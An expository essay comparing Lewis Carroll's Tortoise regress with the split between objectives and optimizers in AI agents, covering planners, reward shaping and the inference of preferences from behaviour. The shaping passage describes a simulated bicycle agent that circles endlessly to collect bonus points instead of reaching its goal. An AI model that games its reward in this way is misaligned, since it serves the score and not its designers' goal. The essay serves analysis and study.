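# Objectives and Optimizers in AI Agents, and Lewis Carroll's Tortoise

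## Premises, rules and goals

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in an environment, such as moving pieces in a game, steering a robot, or editing the files of a software project. Researchers usually describe such a system in terms of an objective and an optimizer. The objective scores outcomes or actions, for example by adding points for a delivered parcel and subtracting points for a broken one. The optimizer is the procedure the system runs to find and carry out actions that score well. An objective alone doesn't produce any action, so a robot could store one in its memory and never leave its dock.

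Much of the writing about the dangers of advanced AI concerns coherent agents, whose preferences, beliefs and choices are consistent in roughly the way rational choice theory in economics requires. Some authors draw conclusions about an agent's goals from its coherence. How far anyone can do that depends on whether coherence is a fact about what the agent wants or about how it works. A puzzle in the philosophy of logic, more than a century old, depends on a similar distinction, between the statements a reasoner accepts and the reasoning he does with them.

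### Carroll's regress

In 1895 the journal *Mind* published a three-page dialogue, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Its characters come from Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start. In the dialogue he has overtaken it after all and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course, one that most people expect to finish in two or three steps, and takes the steps from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry. Slightly reworded, they are:

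- **A.** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** Both sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** So both sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. But the Tortoise says that a reader of Euclid might accept A and B and still not accept the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as such a reader and to use logic to force it to accept Z.

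Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the conditional. The Tortoise agrees, provided he writes it in his notebook as C. It now accepts A, B and C, and Achilles says it must therefore accept Z, because if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, which a reader might also fail to see, and has him write it down as D. It grants D but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that logic will force it to accept Z, and has to write down another conditional, E. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

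C fails because it covers only the step from A and B to Z. Once Achilles has written C down, the Tortoise has to get from A, B and C to Z. D covers that step, but writing D down makes a list of four premises, and D does not cover the step from all four. Each new conditional covers the step from the premises above it but also lengthens the list, so the Tortoise never has a conditional that covers the whole list. The Tortoise does not contradict itself by declining to conclude Z, since it never says that Z is false.

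The premises Achilles adds do not strengthen the argument. If Z follows from A and B, it follows without the additions. C might help a reader who had not noticed the connection, but the Tortoise has noticed it and does not need more information.

In *Rules and Self-Citation*, Simchen (2023) tries to stop the regress with a premise that refers to itself. He recasts the argument as modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", and adds a premise to the effect that q follows from the other premises together with this very one. A Tortoise that accepts the new premise, but does not accept that q follows from the whole list, both accepts and does not accept the same statement. (If the self-citing premise is worded as an ordinary conditional about truth, it leads to Curry's paradox, in which self-reference allows anything to be proved. Simchen avoids this by using a pair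 of premises that cite each other.) This may show that the Tortoise's stated attitude is confused, but it does not make the Tortoise draw the conclusion. Simchen himself says that a failure or refusal to draw it remains.

### Accepting a rule and following it

The usual lesson of Carroll's story is that a reasoner follows a rule of inference, and no premise he accepts can take its place. The book chapter *Constructivism and particularism* calls this the Received View and explains that a reasoner has to infer from his premises, and the rules of inference are norms for inferring. If all the rules were turned into premises, he would have a longer list of premises and no way to use it. Seeing that modus ponens is valid is a different mental operation from reasoning by modus ponens.

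The chapter borrows a comparison from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. If knowledge is a map of the world, acting well takes the ability to use the map, and neither a second map nor little flags marking the good routes on the first can supply that ability. Kant had met the same difficulty more than a century before Carroll. Applying a rule takes judgment, and if judgment needed a rule, applying that rule would take more judgment, and so on. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent people can practise but nobody can teach.

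Gilbert Ryle, who in the 1940s distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so, summed up the lesson in a line that Simchen quotes: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed". Simchen thinks this goes too far. On his account, a rule is a representation of behaviour that people use to explain, predict or teach it, and it is a mistake to look for the rule inside the behaviour, like a part in a machine. The Tortoise's failure to draw a conclusion is then, at most, an interesting fact about its psychology.

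Although Ryle and Simchen disagree, neither expects a longer list of premises to produce an inference. Ryle holds that a written rule is no substitute for the practice, and Simchen calls the added premise idle. Simchen also warns that an accurate description of what a system does may not correspond to any component inside it, and this applies to machines too.

### The same regress with desires

The philosopher James Dreier adapted Carroll's puzzle about a Tortoise who will not believe something to a person who will not do something. Dreier's means/ends rule, as reported in Jollimore's *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005), is that if you desire an end and believe that a certain act will achieve it, you ought to do the act. Stated this simply, the rule has awkward consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a hungry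 man who could end his hunger pangs by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. Philosophers have proposed many refinements, mostly to do with costs, alternatives and the chance of success, but the regress does not depend on them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from John Broome in which the rule is missing. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only by deciding to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames reach him. He has the facts right and a goal that going through the window would serve, but he doesn't use them to decide to go through it.

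Suppose we try to cure him by giving him one more desire, the desire to do whatever the means/ends rule requires.

1. The new desire has an end of its own, which is compliance with the rule. The man can work out that going through the window would achieve it.
2. So he now has a desire for an end and a belief about which act would achieve that end. He had a pair of exactly this kind before, when he wanted to live and believed the window would save him.
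3. To get from the new pair to the act, he would have to apply the means/ends rule. That is the very thing he does not do, so the new desire has no effect and he stays where he is.

Adding a further desire, to act on the desire to comply, would fail in the same way, because the desire to follow the rule moves only someone who already follows the rule.

This matters for one tempting account of ordinary motivation. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, asks how a desire for a soda gets a thirsty person to put coins in a vending machine, and among the possible answers he lists a standing desire to take the means to one's ends, whatever they may be. Natural selection, he notes, would favour creatures that had it. If this is a desire on the same footing as the desire for soda, it needs something to connect it to the coins, and we are back on the windowsill. If it is a disposition, a settled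 tendency to do what one believes will achieve one's ends, no such problem arises, because a tendency operates without anyone having to take it up and act on it. "Means-end disposition" is a convenient name for it. (Finlay's own view is that nobody desires an end without some motivation towards what he believes to be the means, which would raise the question of whether the man on the windowsill wants to live at all.)

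Philosophers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from the practical regress. Peter Railton uses it against a sceptic who asks why he should be practically rational. Railton argues that the sceptic, by asking, already shows a commitment to serving his ends and cannot treat that commitment as one more end he might drop. Dreier goes further and concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. He argues that nobody can give reasons to a person who will not pass from ends to means, so accepting the means/ends rule is a condition of having reasons for action at all. Korsgaard uses the regress against philosophers who take the requirements of reason to be facts that we discover, since any such fact would need a further fact requiring us to apply it.

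These larger claims are shaky. Against Railton, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the sceptic can regard her instrumental rationality as a capacity she exercises, and then reasonably ask why she should exercise it. Against Dreier, it objects that even if someone needs a certain disposition in order to have reasons, nothing follows about what those reasons are. This objection seems right, since needing ears to hear music does not settle what music there is. Brunero (2005) also argues against both Railton and Dreier, and concludes only that instrumental rationality is a commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means, and that it cannot itself be one of the items combined, because that would start a regress. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts this smaller conclusion, and a comparison with AI agents needs only that.

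### Objectives, policies and planners

"Objective" covers two kinds of function that are distinct in the technical literature. A reward function, commonly used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), assigns a numerical score to an action in a given situation. A utility function assigns a numerical score to a whole outcome.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action a system takes in each situation, or the probability of each action, such as turning left nine times in ten. It is the complete pattern of the system's behaviour, including what the system would do in situations that never come up.

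To get from a reward function R to a policy takes an optimizer. Written as a mathematical function, the optimizer is a planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

A delivery robot at a junction can reach the customer in three steps by going left or five by going right. The reward function R gives 10 points for a delivered parcel and takes off 1 for every step, so going left scores 7 and going right scores 5. A planner that maximizes the score returns the policy "go left", one that minimizes it returns "go right", and a third ignores R and tosses a coin. All three are given the same table of numbers, and nothing in the table favours one planner over another.

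A planner specifies only which policy goes with which reward function, not how the system arrives at that policy. Two robots have the same planner if they would follow the same policy for every reward function, even if one adds up the points for each route before it sets off and the other, after long training, turns left at a junction out of something like habit. Simchen similarly points out that the rule for addition does not settle whether someone who adds 57 to 68 should start with the tens or the units. The procedures a system actually runs, whether engineers wrote them or training produced them, are called its architecture.

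Economists and decision theorists also use "utility function" in a stricter sense, based on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities for each outcome. A utility function in this sense assigns a number to each outcome. It represents the agent's preferences if the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists if and only if the preferences obey four axioms. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it prefers tea to water. Continuity means that an agent with that ranking finds some gamble between tea and water exactly as good as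 coffee for certain. Independence means that if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee when the remaining 70% brings the same thing in both gambles. The numbers are then fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale.

The theorem does not require the agent to store those numbers or calculate with them. An observer could work them out from the agent's preferences even if the agent had never stored a number. So "utility function" may refer to a table that a program uses or to a summary of how an agent ranks things. Inferring the table from the summary requires an assumption about the agent's architecture that does not follow from the axioms.

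### The comparison with AI agents

An AI agent's objective corresponds to a premise in Carroll's dialogue, and its optimizer corresponds to a rule of inference.

| Case | What the reasoner or system has | What takes it further | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll's argument | Premises A and B | Inferring by the rule | Belief in Z |
| Dreier's practical version | A desire and a belief about means | The means-end disposition | An act |
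| An AI agent | An objective and information about its situation | The optimizer | A policy, and the actions it gives |

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the regress in this way to support the view that coherence is a property of the optimizer.

The same regress arises for the robot at the junction. Suppose an engineer finds that it goes right, and tries to fix this by adding a bonus of 5 points to the objective for taking whichever route scores higher under R. Left now scores 12 and right still scores 5, but the minimizing planner still goes right and the coin-tossing planner still tosses its coin. The engineer can add another 5 points for the route that scores higher under the revised table, raising left to 17, with the same result. Each bonus changes the scores but not what these planners do with them, just as Achilles adds premises to his notebook without changing what the Tortoise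 does with premises.

But the parallel is imperfect, as a slightly different planner shows. Suppose the planner chooses the better route more often as the gap between the scores widens, using a standard formula in which the probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). Under the original R, the gap is 2 points and the robot goes left about 88% of the time. The first bonus widens the gap to 7, and the robot goes left about 99.9% of the time. This change to the objective makes the behaviour more reliable, which no added conditional did for the Tortoise. It works only because the planner already favoured higher scores, just as C might prompt a careless reader of Euclid who was willing to infer. So the regress rules out building an optimizer from nothing by adding to an objective, but not improving a weak optimizer's results that way.

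Inference rules and planners also differ in what counts as a mistake. Modus ponens is valid, so a reasoner who goes from "p" and "if p, then q" to "not q" has made an error regardless of what he wants. Nothing is mathematically wrong with the minimizing planner, and it looks broken only to someone who already assumes that the robot is meant to maximize R. A person who watched the robot go right without having seen the table might reasonably suppose that it was succeeding at something else.

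## The view that coherence belongs to the optimizer

Carroll's Tortoise would reach Z if it had a settled tendency to add Y to its beliefs whenever it already believed X and "if X, then Y". In *Created Already In Motion*, a blog post about morality, Yudkowsky (2008) calls such a tendency a dynamic. The post argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because an argument affects only something that already has the right dynamics. A rock doesn't have them, so someone could recite X, "if X, then Y", and every longer conditional in Achilles' notebook to it, and it would never get to Y.

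He defines dynamics as the manipulations that a system performs over time on the data in its memory. A sheet of paper can therefore hold only a description of a dynamic, which does nothing by itself.

A mind that draws conclusions may still do nothing about them. To show this, he makes up a word, "fuzzle", which works roughly like "right", and describes a mind that believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It also believes that there is a toddler on the tracks, so by modus ponens it concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. To act on this conclusion, it needs a separate dynamic that sends any act it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its actions. Suppose it lacks that dynamic, and we give it the belief that sending fuzzle acts to the action system is itself fuzzle. It now believes that two things are fuzzle and does neither.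 The man on the windowsill had the same problem with his desire to follow the means/ends rule.

The post then extends Carroll's argument to self-modification. Suppose the mind studies how minds work and correctly proves that minds with the missing dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it. The mind believes the proof, but this changes nothing unless the mind already has a dynamic of replacing its own source code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

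The post does not discuss coherence, but its argument extends easily to the topic. In an AI agent, a stored objective is data, while a running optimizer consists of dynamics. An agent can be consistent or inconsistent in its choices only if it makes some, and the optimizer makes them. On this view, coherence is a fact about how the agent works, and nobody could find it by inspecting the objective alone.

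### One reward function, four planners

A small game makes the view easier to judge. At the start, going left earns 2 points and ends the game. Going right earns 0 points and leads to a second choice, between 10 points and 1 point, which ends the game. The reward function R consists of these four numbers.

A greedy planner compares only the next rewards, 2 and 0, so it goes left and ends with 2 points. A two-step planner adds up the rewards along each route, so it goes right and collects the 10. A planner that minimises the next reward also goes right, because 0 is less than 2, and then takes the 1. A planner that ignores R and tosses a coin at each choice averages 3.75 points, since half its games end at once with 2 and the other half average 5.5.

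The greedy planner takes 10 points over 2 when they are side by side, but takes the 2 when the 10 is one step further away. It has no stable ranking of the two outcomes. The inconsistency doesn't come from R, because 10 is greater than 2 in both arrangements. The two-step planner works from the same numbers and gets the 10 both times. The difference between the coherent agent and the incoherent one here lies entirely in the optimizer, which makes this about the best case for the view.

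The minimising planner, oddly, does fine on consistency. It ends this game with 1 point, which is also what it would pick if we offered it 1, 2 and 10 side by side. It is no use to anyone who wants points, but its choices fit together, so coherence and a high score are not the same thing. (Whether an observer could tell it apart from a planner that maximizes some other reward function is a separate problem.)

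The example depends on the form of the objective. When an objective gives each outcome a single number, the ranking is automatically transitive, so circular choices must come from somewhere else. But a program could store its preferences in pairs, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. An optimizer that picks the stored favourite from each pair will then make circular choices because the stored preferences are circular. A more sophisticated optimizer might detect the circle, but it could escape only by overriding part of its objective. The view is therefore right about reward and utility functions, whose form guarantees a consistent ranking, but too strong as a claim about everything that could guide a system's choices.

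### Putting the planning into the reward

Now add a bonus of 3 to the reward for going right at the start, and count the results in the original points.

| Planner | Under R | Points | With the bonus | Original points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Left | 2 | Right, then the 10 | 10 |
| Two-step | Right, then the 10 | 10 | Right, then the 10 | 10 |
| Minimising | Right, then the 1 | 1 | Left | 2 |
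| Coin-tossing | Random | 3.75 on average | Random | 3.75 on average |

The greedy planner now does as well as the two-step planner, although it still looks only one step ahead. Whoever chose the bonus did the planning that the greedy planner could not do. That person looked past the first step, saw the 10, and picked a number large enough to beat the 2 on the left.

The minimising planner responds in the opposite way and goes left. It earns one point more than before, but only because the bonus happens to drive it off the route where it did worst. The bonus has no effect on the coin-tossing planner. So an objective can contain the results of planning done elsewhere, but the agent still needs some procedure that responds to it in the right direction.

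Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning call such bonuses reward shaping, and the bonuses can backfire. Klassen (2016) gives an example in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If it gets 3 extra points for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so it can earn more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw similar behaviour in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

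*Policy invariance under reward transformations* supplies a remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later points count as much as earlier ones. The policies that were optimal before the bonus are then exactly the ones that are optimal after it. The paper also proves that no other kind of added bonus is safe in general, without further assumptions about the environment.

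When γ is 1, the bonuses along a complete route add up to the potential of the end minus the potential of the start, whichever route the agent takes. In the small game, suppose the second junction has a potential of 3 and the start and end have 0. Going right then adds a bonus of 3, but leaving the junction subtracts 3, so the final rewards of 10 and 1 become 7 and −2. The three complete routes still total 2, 10 and 1, so the two-step planner's choice doesn't change. The greedy planner compares 3 with 2 and then picks the 7, so the bonus makes it go right even though no route's total has changed.

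The most helpful potential for a state is the highest total that an agent can still earn from there, which is 10 at the start, 10 at the junction and 0 at the end. With this potential, going left from the start scores 2 − 10 = −8 and going right scores 10 − 10 = 0. At the junction, the better option scores 10 − 10 = 0 and the worse one scores 1 − 10 = −9. Every correct move scores 0 and every mistake immediately scores less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Klassen remarks that this potential would make learning easy. However, working out its values requires solving the game first.

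### How much a better reward can do

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied the tradeoff between reward and planning using a simulated bird that looks for worms in a grid of three corridors. The worms appear at the far ends, and the designers wanted the bird to eat as many as possible. They varied how many steps ahead the bird planned, from 0 to 9, and for each depth searched for the reward function that led it to eat the most. The candidate functions combined points for eating with points for actions the bird had not recently taken from the same place.

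At depth 0 the bird moves at random, so the reward function makes no difference. At depth 8 it can plan its way to a worm from anywhere in the grid, so a plain reward for eating is best. At depths in between, the mixed rewards helped a great deal. Sometimes a bird with a mixed reward did at least as well as a bird with the plain reward that planned two steps further ahead.

In a second experiment, the bird could now plan any number of steps ahead, but it could not see a worm until it was on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 0.009 worms per thousand steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about six. With the best mixed reward, which put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, it ate about 75. The bird therefore served the designers' objective best when it mostly pursued novelty. An agent that also kept track of where it had already looked ate about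 115 per thousand steps, so the better reward did not fully make up for the bird's limitations.

Sorg and colleagues found these rewards by simulating the bird repeatedly with different weights, so the researchers did the computation that the bird did not. In another of their experiments, with a swinging two-jointed arm, a better reward helped at every setting except one, where the agent divided its possible positions and speeds too coarsely to use the extra information.

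The best reward therefore depends on the machine that will receive it, and so does the best optimizer. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best program for a particular machine. It defines a perfectly rational agent without reference to a machine, as one that follows whichever rule from observations to actions scores highest. The two agents behave differently because computing takes time. A program could find the perfect move by searching a game to its end, but in any realistic setting the next observation would arrive before the search finished.

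Chess shows the same trade at a much larger scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through future moves, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained neural networks to predict the estimates. To play, the largest network scores each legal move, and a simple rule picks the highest score. It does no explicit search, yet it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It was still weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament among the programs, it rated 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data.

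The rule that picks the move is easy to overlook because it takes about one line of code. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to score positions instead of moves. The rule for those networks has to pick the move that leads to the lowest score, because the opponent plays next and the score is the opponent's chance of winning. If someone swapped this rule with the one that picks the highest-scoring move, both programs would play terrible chess with the same networks.

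The network has to compute these scores rather than look them up, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that it never saw in training. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, a different network that also plays at grandmaster level without search. They broke its internal computation into small components and suppressed them to see what changed. In one position, where White can give checkmate with a queen move, they traced how information about the squares a bishop controls and about a rook's defence contributed to the probability the network gave that move. The network gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced this to the network giving too much weight to a defensive issue around another pawn.

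Producing a score can itself take something like tactical reasoning. Scoring with four numbers on a sheet of paper involves no planning, but scoring with a network that has hundreds of millions of weights might. When such a network serves as the objective, it may do part of the work we would credit to an optimizer, so the boundary between objective and optimizer is partly our choice.

### Whether dynamics need further dynamics

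A reader called Ari objected in the comments on *Created Already In Motion* that the Tortoise could start the same regress with dynamics. Suppose a mind believes that X is fuzzle and has a dynamic, Dynamic 1, that sends fuzzle acts to the action system. The Tortoise could say that the mind also needs a Dynamic 2 for running Dynamic 1, a Dynamic 3 for running Dynamic 2, and so on.

The reply in the thread was that "dynamics don't say things; they do things". This seems right. Achilles could write his conditional C in the notebook because it is a statement, but the Tortoise could then choose whether to use it. A process runs without anyone having to use it. If a mind really has Dynamic 1, the act has already gone to the action system by the time we ask what tells the mind to run Dynamic 1.

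We can still ask what makes a process happen. A greedy program compares 2 with 0 because a processor executes its instructions, and the processor executes them because of how its circuits respond to voltages. But these are descriptions of one event at different levels, so the program does not have to finish the lower levels before it starts the comparison. Ari's regress does, however, apply to written descriptions of dynamics. If we store the sentence "send fuzzle acts to the action system" in the mind's memory, something has to read it and carry it out.

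Having a dynamic can be a matter of degree. Another reader of the post had known the word "aqueduct" and that *aqua* is Latin for water, but had never connected the two. He suspected that people often miss inferences because they never hold the relevant facts in working memory at the same time. People who can do modus ponens still don't do it every time they could, and an agent's optimizer may be similarly unreliable.

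Someone else asked whether a silicon chip is technically a rock. It more or less is, but it runs programs only after a factory has rebuilt it.

### Programs and prompts

In an ordinary computer, the program is stored in memory as data. If we change that data, the machine follows a different procedure, so it may seem that data can supply dynamics after all.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a strong version of this for transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a very simple language, whose instructions move along two tapes of 0s and 1s, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit there, or halt. The transformer carries out the program and writes down each step. Both the transformer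 and the prompt are necessary, because a finite network cannot have memorised infinitely many functions and a finite prompt cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs.

They designed that transformer by hand to run such programs. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, without changing its weights. They wrote one system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with which the model correctly applied 2,027 rules for replacing short strings of symbols with others. Together these rules simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The setup also needs a loop outside the prompt that feeds the model the next few symbols and adds its output to the end of the string.

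A prompt can therefore contain a planner as well as an objective. If we gave a capable language model the four rewards of the small game and told it to look two steps ahead, it would probably collect the 10. If we told it to take the smallest reward at every step, it would probably end with 1. The prompt would set the procedure in both cases, but only because training had already given the model a strong tendency to follow instructions. For a model without that tendency, the line "follow the instructions below" would be one more statement like the premises the Tortoise accepts without drawing the conclusion. Ari, who had raised the regress of dynamics, made a related point about computers. Some machines can run any program, but programming can't give that ability to a machine that lacks it.

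Models also differ in how fully they pursue a goal set by a prompt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how far models use their capabilities towards a given goal. The tasks involve gathering information, thinking and carrying out plans, and separate subtasks measure each model's capabilities. These subtasks matter because an agent that keeps failing may simply lack the ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. Most of the models failed to use their capabilities fully on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Newer models may well do better, but these models were given the goal and were able to do more towards it, so their shortfall is hard to blame on the objective.

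Stored programs also make it possible for an agent to rewrite its own optimizer, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind with his proof about better minds. Suppose we add a third option at the start of the small game, which pays 0, installs the two-step planner and returns the agent to the start. We also store a proof in the greedy planner's memory that the two-step planner earns 10. The greedy planner compares rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and goes left. It has the means to improve itself and the proof that it should, but the benefit comes a step too late for it to count. A bonus of 3 for installing the new planner would change its choice. So the power to rewrite itself is not enough, and the planner that makes the decision also has to respond to what the rewriting would achieve. (Whether losing points tends to push agents into such repairs is another matter.)

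### Causes and justification

When Achilles says that "Logic would take you by the throat", he fails to distinguish between what follows from the premises, what it is reasonable for the Tortoise to accept, and what the Tortoise does accept.

Z follows from A and B, whatever anyone believes. That doesn't settle whether the Tortoise should believe Z, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1970. If the Tortoise had measured the triangle and found the two sides unequal, it would be sensible to doubt one of the premises instead. And even when a conclusion is plainly reasonable, people sometimes don't draw it because they aren't paying attention or can't bear for it to be true.

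The same questions have separate answers in the small game. Given R and the layout of the game, going right and taking the 10 scores highest. It is less certain that anyone should want the machine to go right, since the 10 might be a typing error, or R might leave out something important, such as a frozen pond on the way to the second junction. Whether the machine does go right depends on its planner. Dynamics explain what the machine does but have no bearing on whether R is any good.

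Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, states Carroll's puzzle as the question of how the Tortoise can fail to accept Z when it agrees that C is a truth of logic. If the question is about causes, the answer is simply that the Tortoise lacks a dynamic or that something has interfered with it. But much of the philosophical interest lies in what entitles a reasoner to go from A and B to Z, and what is wrong with one who won't. Dynamics don't help answer those questions. Suppose a mind adds X to its beliefs whenever it believes Y and "if X, then Y". Told that rain makes streets wet, it infers rain from every wet street. This mind has as much of a dynamic as any logician, but it reasons badly. One reader of the 2008 post similarly objected that having to start somewhere does not show that you have started in the right place.

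So the comparison with Carroll works for explaining what causes an agent's behavior, but mostly fails for questions of justification. That may not matter much to an engineer who wants to know why a robot went left, because the procedures the robot runs explain it. It matters more to anyone who hopes to show that an agent ought to be coherent. The greedy planner compares 2 with 0 correctly every time, so we can call it defective only by a standard outside the planner, such as the engineer's interest in total points. The proof that a two-step planner would earn 10 gives the engineer a good reason to install one, even though the greedy planner cannot use the proof.

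## The view that behaviour cannot separate objective from optimizer

A greedy planner takes 2 points on the left when 10 lie two steps away on the right. We can tell that it is short-sighted only because we have seen its rewards. Someone who could only watch it play might think that it plans well and likes something on the left. Anyone who wants to help the agent needs to know which is true, because they should steer it to the right only if it is short-sighted.

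Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour cannot settle such questions, however long it continues. Their paper is about people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, often so that an AI system can pursue it for them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person's environment and whole policy are already known, so further observation would add nothing.

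### Any policy fits any reward function

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

An observer who knows only π can't rule out a planner that ignores the reward, though such a planner may look like a cheat. We normally dismiss it by assuming that people do roughly what serves their ends, but behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption about the planner.

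In the small game, the options at the second junction are "up", which gives a reward of 10, and "down", which gives a reward of 1. The greedy planner's policy is to go left at the start, and it would go up if it reached the second junction. Every pair in this table produces exactly that policy.

| Pair | Left | Right | Up | Down | What the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Highest next reward |
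| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left and up, whatever the rewards |
| Obedient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Highest next reward |
| Obedient, signs reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Lowest next reward |
| Original, signs reversed | −2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | Lowest next reward |
| Far-sighted | 12 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Highest total |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent pair, the obedient pair and its reversal degenerate. The indifferent planner goes left and up whatever the reward, so its rewards can all be zero. The obedient pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, so its greedy planner follows the policy perfectly. Reversing the signs gives a reward that penalizes following the policy and a planner that seeks penalties, so the agent still follows the policy.

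The far-sighted pair describes an agent that plans two steps ahead and values what is on the left at 12, so it is not degenerate.

Control engineers often write down costs and have a machine minimize them, so a reversed sign is less strange than it looks. The danger comes when an observer separates the reward function from its optimizer and gives it to a helper that maximizes. A helper that maximized −R would steer the agent away from points.

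### Why simple explanations do not help

Many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of them.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself.
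2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. They are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, which puts them close to the minimum.
3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably a good deal more complex.

They prove versions of the first two steps and conjecture the third. They support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail a realistic planner would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are biased, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments.

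This doesn't quite establish the third step. A pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. A list of a chess program's moves in every position would be astronomically long. The shortest description of its policy is probably a search procedure, which is a planner, plus a definition of winning, which is a reward function. The obedient pair for that program would also need the search procedure, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. Human behaviour might be like this, though nobody knows.

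Even then, the sensible pair would be shorter by only a few lines. That may be enough for an observer who halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, since an explanation ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. But a ten-bit difference can easily depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for minimizing and none for maximizing, the original pair with its signs reversed may well be shorter.

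Someone could design a language in which the program "0" prints the sensible pair and every other pair needs a program pages long. The complexities that two languages assign to a pair differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing both signs or turning a policy into a reward for following it, add at most c bits. In these languages the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem, but choosing one because it makes the sensible pair short assumes in advance which pair is right.

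Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The obedient pair looks slow, because the greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action to find out which one earns the point. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it is about as fast as the policy itself.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose a helper has to act for someone whose reward function it doesn't know. Its regret is the difference between the best score it could have achieved under that person's reward function and the score it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy π that the helper follows,

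max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The right-hand side is half the regret of the worst possible policy under the least favourable reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret is at least this large under some reward function.

A single choice between two buttons shows where the half comes from. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper that always presses the left button risks a regret of 2, because left might be worth −1 and right 1. A helper that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and any other odds raise that maximum. The best guarantee is therefore half the largest possible regret, and the helper achieves it by choosing at random, regardless of what it has seen.

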